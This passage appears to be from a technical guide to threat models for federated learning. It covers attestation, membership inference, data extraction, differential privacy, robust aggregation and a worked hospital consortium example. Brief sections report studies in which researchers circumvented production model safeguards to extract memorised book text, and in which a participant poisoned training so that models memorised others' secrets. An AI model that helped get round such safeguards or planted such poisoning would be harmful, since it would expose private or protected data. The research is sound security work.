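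TEE Anchor leaves out hardware tampered with before delivery and attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines. A second-hand server could bring both problems, since its previous owner may have extracted its key. The organisation would then certify a processor that the attacker can impersonate. Sakurai suggests resetting the platform's secrets at deployment where the chip allows it. An organisation that sells a server must also revoke that server's certificate.

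Sakurai compares these methods with others, which differ mainly in who vouches for the machine:

| Method | Who vouches | Whom the customer must trust, besides the chip maker |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof of Cloud* | The cloud provider, through its TPMs | The provider's data centre and the TPM |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that manages the machine | That organisation's physical security and its list |
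| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner, for Intel chips only | The owner |
| AMD's VLEK keys | AMD, which certifies keys for registered cloud providers | The cloud provider |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations that keep a joint register | The members who inspect machines, and a majority of the voters |

None of these methods stops an interposer. They let a customer refuse machines outside a trusted organisation's control, which helps only if that organisation is not the adversary.

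### Data centre, hospital, phone and private home

A threat model for a guarded data centre can reasonably leave interposers out of scope if its adversaries are other tenants, remote intruders or administrators without access to the building. It should name the provider and the controls it relies on, such as two-person access to the racks, and require proof that the job runs in that data centre. The exclusion is hard to defend if the adversaries include an OC4 attacker, who has a state's help and legal cover.

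A hospital server room may have little more than a locked door, and cleaners and contractors may have access to the room. A TEE does little to protect the hospital's own records if an intruder can copy them from an unencrypted disk in the next cabinet. It matters more for what belongs to others, such as a company's secret model or other hospitals' updates. Those owners would have to trust the hospital's locks and staff, and a TEE Anchor certificate would confirm only that the machine belonged to the hospital.

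A phone's owner always has physical access to it. This matters little for privacy when the data belong to the owner, although a thief may want them. It matters more for poisoning, because the owner may want to run an altered training program and still pass attestation. The 2025 attacks were on servers, so they are not evidence about phones. But if someone extracted an attestation key from a phone, they might use it to pose as thousands of participants, so the coordinator should limit how many participants can use one key.

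Physical access has to be in scope when a machine is in a stranger's house, because the owner controls the software, has unlimited time and may profit from cheating. In the earlier example of a $10 job, a provider earned $2 by working honestly and $9 by sending a fake result that went undetected. If attestation were the only check, the extra $7 per job would cover the price of a $1,000 interposer after 143 jobs, not counting the provider's labour. An operator should therefore treat an attested machine in a private home like any other untrusted machine, keep checking its results by recomputation, and send it no data that its owner must not see.

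## Deciding whether attacks on the trained model are in scope

A perfectly secure protocol can still leak private inputs through its result. Suppose three parties hold the numbers 3, 5 and 9 and learn only the sum, 17. The first two can add their numbers and subtract the total, 8, from 17 to recover the 9, just as colluding participants could in the toy round. The protocol provides input privacy but not output privacy.

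A system's output, the trained model, can reveal training data even if every update, network link and memory chip stayed secure during training. Usynin and colleagues therefore argue that nobody should call a system "privacy-preserving" if it offers only input privacy, for example through encryption. *Federated Learning Privacy* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2024) describes a much more ambitious expectation, that no server, outsider or participant can infer any private information about anyone's local data. No useful model can meet that expectation if it is taken literally. If a model shows that a drug damages the kidneys, its users learn something about every patient who takes the drug, including patients who contributed no records. A threat model has to set a narrower goal, such as resistance to particular attacks or a limit on how much one person's data can change the result.

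### Four attacks and what training can do about them

| Attack | What the attacker gains | What the training protocol can do |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether a given record was in the training data | Reduce memorisation; add noise that limits each record's influence |
| Extraction | Text or images from the training data | The same; also remove duplicates |
| Copying the model | A working equivalent of the model | Very little if participants receive the parameters |
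| Crafted inputs | Errors in the model's answers | Include such inputs in training, which helps only partly |

An outsider typically copies a model on a company's server by sending it many queries and training a new model on the answers. Federated participants don't need to do this because the coordinator sends them the parameters in every round. To keep the model secret from participants, a designer would need a different arrangement, such as trusted execution environments or a pipeline in which each party holds only a few layers.

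Crafted inputs are examples that an attacker alters slightly to make a finished model fail, such as a photograph with a few changed pixels. They work even on honestly trained models, unlike backdoors, which an attacker plants during training. A participant can search for them on its own copy of the model, where the operator cannot see the attempts. Secure aggregation does not affect this attack, so a threat model for training can reasonably exclude it if whoever deploys the model knows about the exclusion.

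An attacker who holds the parameters also avoids query limits and output filters. For membership inference, however, attacks that use a model's internals are at best marginally better than attacks that use only its outputs, according to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026).

### Membership inference

As with the users of the diabetes app, knowing that someone is in the training data can be enough to reveal a diagnosis, for example when the data come from a study of one disease.

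The usual benchmark is the Likelihood-Ratio Attack (LiRA). The attacker trains many reference models in the same way as the target, half with the record and half without, and scores each model's confidence in the record's correct label. Suppose the scores average 4 (98 per cent confidence) with the record and 2 (88 per cent) without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A score of 3.5 from the target is then e^(1.125 − 0.125), or about 2.7, times as likely if the target trained on the record as if it did not. The attacker concludes that the record was in the training data when this ratio exceeds a chosen threshold.

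*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tests LiRA on language models by training more than 4,000 of them, with 10 million to a billion parameters. The paper measures the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, which is 50 per cent for guessing. This chance stayed below 70 per cent for models that saw each text once and trained on an amount of data suited to their size. Repetition made the attack stronger. For a model with 44 million parameters, it was 62 per cent after one pass over the data and 74 per cent after two passes over half of it. A participant in federated learning may train on the same small dataset in many rounds, so the single-pass results are a poor guide to that participant's risk.

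Jebreel and Sánchez ran LiRA with 256 reference models on image classifiers and a classifier of shopping records. For CIFAR10, they compared three models: an ordinary one, one trained with standard methods to reduce overfitting, and one that used those methods and also started from a model pretrained on other images.

| Training method | Accuracy on new images | Members found, with false alarms for 0.1% of non-members |
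|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 10.3% |
| Methods against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% |
| The same, starting from a pretrained model | 97.0% | 0.5% |

Better training therefore reduced the leak without lowering accuracy. False alarms also matter more when few candidates are members. If 1,000 of 100,000 candidates are members, the attack on the ordinary model flags about 103 members and 99 non-members. Against the pretrained model, it flags about five members and 99 non-members, so a positive result is wrong about 95 per cent of the time. Attackers must also choose the threshold from their own reference models, and Jebreel and Sánchez found that such thresholds often transferred badly to the target, especially when it was well trained.

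These results make it reasonable to exclude membership inference for a phone keyboard, where membership reveals little more than that someone uses the keyboard. They give less reason to exclude it for a medical study. A few unusual patients can be easy to identify even when the average rate is low, and a hospital in the consortium has much of what LiRA requires, including similar data, the model's structure and the training settings.

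Cost is a better reason to exclude membership inference when the model is large. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes the need to retrain models as the main obstacle to using such attacks for routine audits. Training 128 copies of a small medical classifier may take an afternoon, but few organisations could afford to train 128 copies of a large language model. Some newer attacks need only one or two reference models, so a designer who excludes membership inference because of its cost should state how many reference models they assumed an attack would need.

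### Extraction of training data

A model can be vulnerable to membership inference without reproducing its training text. In one test by Hayes and colleagues, the LiRA attack ranked texts by how likely they were to be in the training data, and 713 of the top 1,000 were. But an attacker who knew the first 50 tokens of the most exposed training text would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of generating the next 50. Designers should therefore test for membership inference and text extraction separately.

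Llama 3.1 70B has memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost entirely. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) report this in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, which tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models had memorised little of most books. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens and calculated its probability of producing the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1 per cent. This threshold is demanding, since a model that gives every correct token a 90 per cent chance produces all 50 only about 0.5 per cent of the time.

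Commercial services add safeguards against such copying. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues still extracted 95.8 per cent of the Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They had to circumvent safeguards for Claude and GPT-4.1 but not for the other two. Most of their experiments with other books recovered 10 per cent or less. Famous books probably appear in training data many times, so these results are weak evidence about whether a single private letter could be extracted. They give a stronger reason not to rely on output filters, which a federated participant can remove from its own copy of the model anyway.

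In *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), four participants used federated learning to fine-tune language models for 60 rounds, using each example only once. The attacker gave the shared model the first 80 per cent of an email and asked for the rest. A model with 8 billion parameters completed up to 1.6 per cent of the emails almost perfectly, compared with about 0.5 per cent for a model with 1 billion parameters in the same rounds. Some emails end in standard phrases, so the models may have guessed some of these endings. A participant, unlike an outsider who sees only the final model, can also compare successive versions of the model. A word whose probability has just risen is more likely to be in somebody's data. Guo and colleagues report that this comparison increased leakage in unprompted text by about 10 per cent on average.

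In *Simple Yet Effective*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divided Chinese legal documents among five participants. The attacker followed the protocol and prompted the shared model with phrases that preceded personal details in the attacker's own documents. This recovered up to 56.6 per cent of the details that only the victim held. Names, addresses and birthdays were the most exposed. The measure counts a detail as recovered if any of the model's many outputs begins with it, so it does not show that the attacker could tell real details from invented ones or connect a birthday to a name.

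A malicious participant can make the leak much worse. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026), one of ten participants tried to extract 100 secrets, such as identity numbers, that the others held. The attacker knew the format of the records but not the secrets. It trained the shared model to reject similar but false values, which pushed the model towards memorising the true ones when honest participants trained on them. Without the attack, the nine language models tested gave at most 7 per cent of the secrets a probability above one half. With the attack, they did so for 83 to 100 per cent. Average scores on standard benchmarks fell by less than one point for eight of the nine models.

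The coordinator in that experiment used plain averaging, so the result doesn't show whether robust aggregation would help. It does show that poisoning can threaten privacy as well as accuracy. A threat model that assumes participants are semi-honest when analyzing privacy, and malicious only when analyzing poisoning, would miss this attack.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits all attacks of this type at once, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Let M be a training procedure that uses randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

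Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If δ is zero, adding or changing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. That factor is about 2.7 for ε = 1, 7.4 for ε = 2 and 22,000 for ε = 10. Suppose an attacker initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a record was in the data. After seeing the model, the attacker can be at most 73 per cent sure at ε = 1 and 88 per cent at ε = 2, but 99.995 per cent at ε = 10.

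The formula also limits LiRA. At ε = 2, an attack that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of non-members can correctly identify at most 0.74 per cent of members, plus δ. LiRA identified 10.3 per cent of members against the ordinary CIFAR10 model. Against the pretrained model it identified 0.5 per cent, which is below the limit, but that model had no guarantee against a stronger attack.

The δ term allows rare results that break the e^ε limit. A procedure that publishes one randomly chosen record from n satisfies the formula with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, even though it always exposes somebody. Designers therefore usually want δ to be well below 1/n.

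The usual training method limits the length of each record's gradient and adds random noise to the sum. Repeated use of the data weakens the privacy guarantee. Under the simplest rule, the ε values of all the rounds add up, so 1,000 rounds at ε = 0.01 give at most ε = 10, though more careful accounting often gives a lower figure. Participants see every version of the model, so the calculation has to cover every round, not just the final release.

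Al Mamun and colleagues claim that their attack gets around differential privacy. In a test on a small language model, noise stopped the model from generating a secret number, so they ranked candidate numbers by how sharply the model's error rose when they changed a few of each candidate's digits. The true number ranked first only in runs with ε = ∞, which have no privacy guarantee. At ε = 10 it was in the top 100, but its score was below the average for the false numbers. The differential privacy guarantee holds whatever the other records contain, including poisoned ones, so these results do not contradict it.

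In the same test, without poisoning, the model's error rose from 0.68 with almost no noise to 4.77 at ε = 10. An operator under pressure to deliver a useful model might reduce the noise until the privacy guarantee was worthless and still advertise "differential privacy".

### Who adds the noise

Participants who do not trust the coordinator have to add the noise themselves, at a cost in accuracy that a simple mean can illustrate.

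Suppose 10,000 people each hold a number between 0 and 1, and an analyst wants the mean under differential privacy with ε = 1. One person can change the mean by at most 1/10,000. A trusted coordinator can add noise from a Laplace distribution (symmetric, with a sharp peak) whose standard deviation is √2 times that maximum change divided by ε, which gives a typical error of 0.00014.

If each person adds noise to their own answer, the noise has to hide a change of up to 1, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.4. Averaging 10,000 independent noise values divides this by √10,000, or 100, leaving a typical error of 0.014. This is 100 times the error with a trusted coordinator at the same ε. If 3,000 of the 10,000 people have a disease, the coordinator's count will typically be wrong by one or two people, and the count from individually protected answers by about 141. To match the coordinator's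 error in the mean, the analyst would need 100 million people.

| Who adds the noise | Whom each person has to trust | Typical error in the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | The coordinator, its staff and its defences against intruders | 0.00014 |
| Participants jointly, with secure aggregation | Enough other participants to add their shares, and the aggregation protocol | 0.00014 if all are honest; 0.0002 if the design allows for half adding none |
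| Each participant alone | Only their own software | 0.014 |

The joint method looks like by far the best compromise on these figures, but it needs the certified keys and the limit on colluders that secure aggregation requires. Noise that each participant adds alone needs neither, which may justify its much larger error when participants distrust everyone else.

Cartmell and Williams describe noise added on the device and noise added during aggregation as variants with different guarantees and overhead. A threat model should also state who can see the data before the noise is added.

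### Records, sequences, people and institutions

The formula also doesn't specify what counts as one record. If a hospital protects each visit at ε = 1, then by the simplest rule a patient with 20 visits is protected only at ε = 20. For phones, the coordinator can limit the size of each participant's whole update and add noise scaled to that limit, which protects everything one phone contributes. A person with two phones would still count as two participants.

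How well differential privacy protects a document depends on the unit the guarantee covers. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, trained a language model with a billion parameters from scratch with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may contain several short documents or part of a long one. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate units. For a letter that appears in seven sequences, ε could therefore be as high as 14. Leaving δ aside, that would allow the letter to change the probability of a training result by a factor of about 1.2 million. If copies of the letter also appeared on several websites, ε could be higher still.

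The stated δ is also large enough to allow a procedure that publishes one random training sequence. The dataset has 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences, so the chance of publishing any given sequence would be 7.9 × 10⁻¹¹, which is below δ. VaultGemma's training instead uses Gaussian noise, whose protection weakens gradually. But a reader can learn this only from the description of the method, because the two published numbers are consistent with either procedure.

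Sinha and colleagues also tested directly for memorised text by giving VaultGemma 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples. It never continued with the original text, even approximately. Every earlier Gemma model they tested without differential privacy had memorised a detectable amount. However, the protection made the model much less capable. VaultGemma scored 11 per cent on a set of trivia questions, compared with 40 per cent for Gemma 3 of the same size, and Sinha and colleagues compare its usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

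Protecting a whole institution takes much more noise than protecting one person. If the 10,000 people in the earlier example belong to ten institutions of equal size, one institution can change the mean by 0.1 instead of 0.0001. The trusted coordinator's typical error then rises from 0.00014 to 0.14, which makes the mean almost useless. A consortium of ten can usually protect only individuals, and it should state in its threat model that members may learn facts about one another, such as an unusually high death rate.

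### The European Data Protection Board's test

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted Opinion 28/2024 on when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. A model qualifies only if the likelihood that someone could extract the training subjects' personal data from it, or obtain that data through queries, is insignificant. The assessment covers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, which under EU law depend on factors such as cost, time and available technology.

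This test is closer to RAND's scale of attackers than to differential privacy, because the Board asks what real people might plausibly do. Differential privacy covers an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows every other record. A model could therefore pass the Board's test without any ε if serious attempts at extraction failed, and could fail it despite a published ε. For example, ε = 10 allows an attacker to be nearly certain whether a record was in the training data, and a guarantee for individual sequences may not protect a person who appears in many of them.

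In federated learning, participants can keep the model's parameters, compare successive versions and query their own copies without limit. An assessment that considers only outsiders using a filtered service would therefore leave out some of the most capable attackers.

What counts as reasonably likely also changes as attacks become easier. All the extraction studies described above appeared after the Opinion, and the attacker in Hu and colleagues' experiment needed little beyond its own documents and a copy of the shared model. A developer should date the assessment, list the attacks it covers, and check for newer guidance from the Board and national authorities before relying on it. For example, a developer whose assessment from early 2025 depended on output filters would need to revisit it after Ahmed and colleagues' results.

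## Combining protections built against different adversaries

A group of hospitals may fear both a curious coordinator and members that send poisoned updates. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the coordinator, and Krum discards poisoned ones, but the group cannot simply combine them. In the earlier example of Krum, seven participants sent 1, 3, 4, 4, 8, 20 and 100, and the rule returned 3. Under secure aggregation, the coordinator would receive only the total, 140. Krum requires the distances between updates, which the coordinator could not compute from the total, so it would have to use the plain average, 20.

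Secure aggregation protects privacy from a semi-honest coordinator by hiding individual updates, but the coordinator must inspect those updates to run Krum against malicious participants. Even if a threat model lists a semi-honest coordinator and two malicious participants as in scope and cites a valid proof for each, at most one of the proofs can apply to the finished system.

### Privacy noise and robust aggregation

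If participants add noise for differential privacy themselves, the coordinator can still see all the noisy updates and run Krum on them. But Krum works less well because the noise pushes honest updates apart.

Suppose each participant limits every record's gradient to a length of 1, sums the gradients in a batch, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each parameter of the sum. In a model with a million parameters, the noise has a length of about √1,000,000 = 1,000. Dividing the sum by the batch size b leaves a gradient at most 1 long and noise about 1,000/b long. With 50 participants and 10 attackers, Krum's proof holds only if the gradient is at least about 20 times as long as the noise, so each batch must have at least 20,000 records, or 200,000 for a model with 100 million parameters.

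With smaller batches, attackers can hide their changes in the noise. At b = 1,000, the noise in each parameter has a standard deviation of 0.001. As in the earlier attack on Krum, an attacker can shift every parameter by half a standard deviation without standing out. The whole shift then has length 0.5, half that of the largest possible gradient.

Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021) came to the same conclusion more generally in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*. When they combined the standard techniques directly, the guarantees worsened as the number of parameters grew, which made training large models practically infeasible.

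A better method can reduce this loss of accuracy but not remove it. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) proves a lower bound on the error of any method that withstands a given share of malicious participants and keeps honest participants' data differentially private from everyone else. The first part of this error comes from the privacy noise alone, and it grows with the number of parameters and shrinks with more participants or more records. The second comes from the attackers alone, and it grows with their share and with the differences between honest participants' data. The third is the attackers' share multiplied by a term for the privacy noise. Adding participants does not reduce this third part if the malicious share stays the same, but adding records per participant does.

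In *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025) get closer to the accuracy possible with a trusted server by giving each pair of participants a secret seed. Each pair uses its seed to add noise that largely cancels in the average, much like the masks in secure aggregation. The server can still apply a robust rule to the noisy updates.

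### Splitting updates between two servers

Two servers can inspect an update that neither of them can read. In the scheme of Qin, Yang and Tang (2025), in *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression*, a participant adds a random mask r to its update g and sends g + r to an update server. A separate mask server can generate r from a seed that the participant gave it before training. Together, they can compute the update's length from

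‖g‖² = ‖g + r‖² + ‖r‖² − 2(g + r)·r

If the update is 3 and the mask r is 40, the update server holds 43, and the formula gives 1,849 + 1,600 − 3,440 = 9, the square of 3. Computing the last term requires numbers from both servers, so the mask server encrypts r and sends it to the update server. The update server multiplies the encrypted r by its own numbers without being able to read r, and the mask server decrypts only the total.

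The servers also measure the angle between each update and a reference gradient, which the mask server computes from a small trusted dataset. They give zero weight to updates that point away from the reference. To save time, the servers use a random matrix to shrink each update before the encrypted step, for example from 11.2 million numbers to about 1,120. This nearly preserves the update's magnitude.

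Qin and colleagues report that shrinking the updates cut computation by a factor of 25 to 35 and traffic between the servers by a factor of about 17. Accuracy stayed stable with up to 40 per cent of participants malicious, but none of the attacks they list targeted their own rule. The reported speeds depend on weak encryption. The security parameter was 512, which their description of the operations implies is the modulus length in bits, and researchers first factored a modulus of that size in 1999. An update server that factored the modulus could, on its own, decrypt the shrunken masks and obtain a shrunken copy of every update. Modern key sizes would make each encrypted operation many times slower.

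The mask server learns each update's length and its similarity to the reference. This is a modest leak if the server is semi-honest, but a malicious one could submit a reference with a single non-zero entry and learn that entry of every participant's update. The update server also receives the reference and could detect this, although the protocol does not require it to check.

### Proving that an update is within bounds

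With a single server, participants can instead prove facts about their own hidden updates. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement about a secret is true and reveals nothing else. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2023) and *EIFFeL* (Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2022) combine such proofs with secure aggregation. A participant proves that its update's norm is below a bound, and the server can reject the update if the proof fails.

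A proof that applies norm bounding to hidden updates limits their length but doesn't restrict their direction. The updates (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8) both have length 1 and pass the same test, although they cancel each other. Suppose 90 honest participants send updates of length 0.5 in one direction and ten attackers send updates of length 1 in the opposite direction. The sum has length 45 − 10 = 35, compared with 50 if all 100 were honest.

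Attacks tailored to a specific check do much more damage than simple ones. *SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) tested several checks on CIFAR10 with 100 participants, ten of them malicious. The table gives the model's accuracy after 500 rounds under the worst of three simple attacks and under an attack tailored to each check.

| Check | Worst simple attack | Tailored attack |
|---|---|---|
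| Norm bound set from the previous round | 77.8% | 21.8% |
| Norm bound set from public data | 78.4% | 12.2% |
| Distance from a reference update | 77.1% | 29.1% |
| Angle to the previous global update | 77.0% | 22.1% |
| SLVR's accuracy check, with a norm bound | 77.2% | 73.3% |

Norm bounding did far better in the tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues, but only 1 per cent of participants were compromised in those tests, rather than 10 per cent. The table also shows that adding a direction test is not enough if the attacker knows the test.

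Checks can also exclude honest participants. In another test by Choi and colleagues, some participants switched from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, and norm bounds based on the old data rejected all their updates. Such bounds could also exclude a hospital with unusual patients. SLVR adapted to the change, but Choi and colleagues had switched off its norm bound for that test, so its results on poisoning and on changing data come from different configurations.

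Cai, Han and Meng (2025), in *VFEFL*, use a proof that also covers direction. The server trains a reference model W₀ on clean data, and each participant proves that it has correctly computed the weight

y = (W · W₀) / (W · W)

for its own hidden model W. The server counts negative weights as zero and adds up the weighted models. Suppose the reference is (1, 0). A participant that sends (3, 4) gets a weight of 3/25 and contributes (0.36, 0.48). If it sends (30, 40), its weight falls to 0.012 and its contribution stays the same, so exaggerating is useless.

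An attacker can still push the total sideways by sending (1, 1), which gets a weight of 0.5 and contributes (0.5, 0.5). Ten such attackers among 100 participants would turn the total by only about 3 degrees if every honest model matched the reference exactly. But an honest model whose cosine with the reference is 0.2 contributes only 0.04 in the reference's direction. If all 90 honest models were like that and their sideways parts cancelled, the attackers would turn the total by about 30 degrees.

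VFEFL needs no second server. It assumes a semi-honest server and at least two honest participants, because if only one were honest, colluders could subtract their own models from the aggregate and recover that participant's model. Two is still a low minimum, since the colluders would learn a weighted sum of just two models. As Cai and colleagues describe it, decryption also needs a key share from every participant, so the scheme suits hospitals better than phones, which can drop out.

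### Having a committee run the checks

SLVR tests updates on records held by the participants. Each participant splits its update and a random sample of its training data into shares and sends them to several nodes, which compute on the shares without seeing the values. For every update, the nodes choose a committee of 2m + 1 participants, where m is the assumed number of malicious ones, and measure how much the update improves the model's accuracy on each member's records. With ten malicious participants among 100, the committee has 21 members, so at least 11 are honest. The nodes drop the five highest and five lowest scores, average the other 11, and exclude the ten updates with the lowest averages, without revealing the scores to anyone.

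SLVR therefore needs an honest majority both among the nodes and on each committee. Even an honest majority on the committee does not fully protect the average. If six members are malicious and give the top score to an accomplice, the nodes drop only five of those scores. With random selection, a committee has six or more malicious members about 0.5 per cent of the time. This probably matters little, since accuracy held even when the tailored attack in the table let malicious members set extreme scores.

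Running time is a larger obstacle. Choi and colleagues simulated three semi-honest nodes on a laptop. With 20 participants, the image model ResNet-18 and a simulated long-distance connection, the accuracy check took about 58 minutes, two thirds longer than with ten participants. The committee also grew by two thirds, from three members to five, but the number of pairs of updates and members more than tripled, from 30 to 100. The published time therefore seems to cover only one update. If so, a full round would take about 19 hours unless the nodes checked updates in parallel, which Choi and colleagues say is possible.

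### Requiring only one honest server

*PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) assumes that all but one of the servers may be malicious and collude. Participants encrypt their updates under a key that the servers create jointly, and every server has to help with decryption. An honest server withholds its help if another server's arithmetic fails a check. Privacy therefore requires only one honest server, but any malicious server can stop every round.

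Because sorting encrypted numbers is slow, all participants in a round multiply their updates by the same secret number, and the servers decrypt and compare the multiplied values. For a model with 818,000 parameters, Kasyap and colleagues measured 1.06 seconds and 16 megabytes of traffic, compared with 4,742 seconds and 11.4 gigabytes for RoFL. More elaborate aggregation rules need more resources. Krum needed 13 gigabytes of traffic with 100 participants and only 100,000 parameters.

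One of the privacy claim's two serious weaknesses is that published commitments can reveal a participant's update. To let servers check one another, each participant publishes a commitment gᵘ for every entry u of its update, where g is a public number. If the entries are whole numbers between 0 and 65,535, anyone can compute all 65,536 possible commitments and look up each entry. Recovering u would be infeasible if it could be any 256-bit number.

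Multiplying by r also preserves the ratios between an update's entries, which can be enough to recover a record. When the servers apply FLTrust, they see every entry multiplied by r and by a reference value they know, so they can divide out the reference. In the earlier example of gradient inversion, the coordinator divided (0.6, 1.0) by 0.2 to recover the record (3, 5). If r is 7,000, the servers are left with 4,200, 7,000 and 1,400, and dividing the first two by the third gives the same record. Kasyap and colleagues add noise to hide r, but it must be small enough to preserve the order of the values, so it barely changes the result. Until someone repairs both weaknesses, a threat model should not rely on this scheme for privacy, even if one server is honest.

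### What each design assumes

The costs below come from different models and machines, so they do not rank the designs.

| Design | Assumption for privacy | Exposed if it fails | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Two semi-honest servers that do not collude | Every update in every recorded round | 25 to 35 times less computation than without shrinking |
| SLVR | Honest majority of computing nodes | Updates and the sampled training records | 58 minutes, apparently for one update |
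| VFEFL | Semi-honest server, at least two honest participants | The only honest participant's model | One decryption per model parameter |
| PRoVEFL | At least one honest server | Every update | 1.06 seconds for 818,000 parameters |

A breach would expose the most in SLVR, because participants share some of their raw records. In the version that Choi and colleagues timed, any two of the three nodes could pool their shares and read those records. None of the four designs adds noise for differential privacy, so attacks on the trained model need a separate defence. Choi and colleagues say this and leave combining the defences to future work.

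### Two servers hired by one company

In the two-server scheme, colluding servers can recover a participant's update with one subtraction. The update server holds 43 and the mask server holds 40, so the update is 3. One seed generates a participant's masks for the whole run, so anyone who obtains the seeds and the update server's logs, even after training, can recover the updates from every recorded round.

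Authors often justify assuming non-collusion by appealing to self-interest. *SMTFL* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) puts participants in groups of three that hide one another's gradients, and assumes that rational participants will not collude unless they benefit. This argument is weak when one company pays both server operators, because the company can also pay them to collude. If its employees have administrator accounts on both servers, they can copy the masks and the masked updates themselves. If the company writes the software for both servers, a single altered release can send the seeds to the update server.

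Shared control also undoes the protection against outsiders. If an intruder has a 5 per cent chance of breaking into each server in a year, and the break-ins are independent, the chance of breaking into both is 0.25 per cent. If one administrator's password opens both servers, and the intruder has a 5 per cent chance of stealing it, the chance of breaking into both is at least 5 per cent.

Non-collusion is more credible if the mask server's operator answers to someone other than the company, such as the hospitals whose data are at stake. The company should have no account on that server and no contractual right to the seeds. The operator should build the software from published code and delete the seeds after training. An auditor can check most of these conditions, but a court with power over both operators could still order them to hand over what they hold. Running the mask server in a trusted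 execution environment would restrict its operator, but this requires trusting the chip maker and whoever guards the machine.

Participants would probably not notice if the servers colluded. Both servers could follow the protocol exactly, reject poisoned updates and produce an accurate model, then pool their records.

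## Writing and checking a threat model: a hospital example

The following case is invented. Twenty hospitals want to train a model that detects a heart condition from scans. Each holds the records of 5,000 patients and may not send them to anyone. A university runs the coordinator on a machine it rents from a cloud company. The hospitals considered adding a second server, but the university would have paid both operators, so they chose a design that does not assume two non-colluding servers.

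The consortium first lists its assets. Patient records must stay confidential, and the model must be accurate, because a wrong diagnosis can injure someone. The hospitals also want training to finish. They plan to publish the model, so they do not need to stop anyone from copying it.

In each round, every hospital limits the length of each patient's contribution to its update and adds noise for differential privacy. The hospitals then use the version of secure aggregation for malicious coordinators, with a threshold of t = 14, so a round can finish with up to six hospitals missing. They also compare digests of the model to check that they all received the same one. Their software stops after 200 rounds, however often the university restarts the training, because every extra round would weaken the privacy guarantee.

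| Adversary | In scope? | Mechanism | Assumption | What is excluded, and who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious university, with up to seven hospitals | Yes, for patient privacy | Secure aggregation, digests, hospitals' own noise | Certified keys; correct software at the other hospitals | Stopping or spoiling the training: consortium board |
| Cloud company | Yes, for patient privacy | The same | The same | Switching off the machine: university, which keeps a second provider ready |
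| Hospital that sends poisoned updates | No | Tests before release, without a guarantee | None | All poisoning: university, as developer of the model |
| Attacker on the network | Yes, except for blocking | TLS, with a certificate for each hospital | Nobody has stolen a private key | Cutting off seven or more hospitals: their network teams |
| Intruder in a hospital's own systems | No | None in the protocol | None | Theft of that hospital's records: the hospital |
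| Supplier of the hospitals' software | No | Two hospitals review and rebuild the code | None | Malicious code: the hospitals' joint security team |
| Authority that certifies the keys | No | None in the protocol | None | False certificates: the health ministry, which audits the authority |
| Anyone who uses the published model | Yes, for patient privacy | Hospitals' own noise | Correct software at the honest hospitals | Crafted inputs: university |

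Hospitals that spy on one another without the university's help need no separate row, because the first row covers a stronger adversary. A malicious university could do anything to the coordinator that the cloud company can, so the same mechanisms cover both. Chip makers exclude from their threat models a technician who attaches an interposer to the memory bus, but these mechanisms cover that attack too, because the coordinator's memory holds only masked updates.

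The software supplier has to be independent of the university, which could otherwise make the hospitals' software upload the raw records.

### The claim

With 20 hospitals and t = 14, the design tolerates seven colluders, and each hospital must add one seventh of the required noise variance. When all 20 take part, the standard deviation of the total noise is about 1.7 times what it would be with a trusted coordinator. If every hospital added the full amount, it would be about 4.5 times as large.

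The consortium sets ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁷, well below one divided by its 100,000 patients. It also allows a chance of 2⁻⁴⁰ per round that the cryptography fails. In the general form of a guarantee, its claim is:

> Over 200 rounds, the training protocol (P) gives each patient's records at one hospital differential privacy with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁷ (G). This holds against a malicious university and cloud company that collude with up to seven hospitals, and against anyone who uses the published model (A). The guarantee assumes that the other hospitals run the correct software and that the authority certifies only the 20 hospitals' keys (S). The chance that the cryptography fails during the run is at most about one in 5.5 billion (d).

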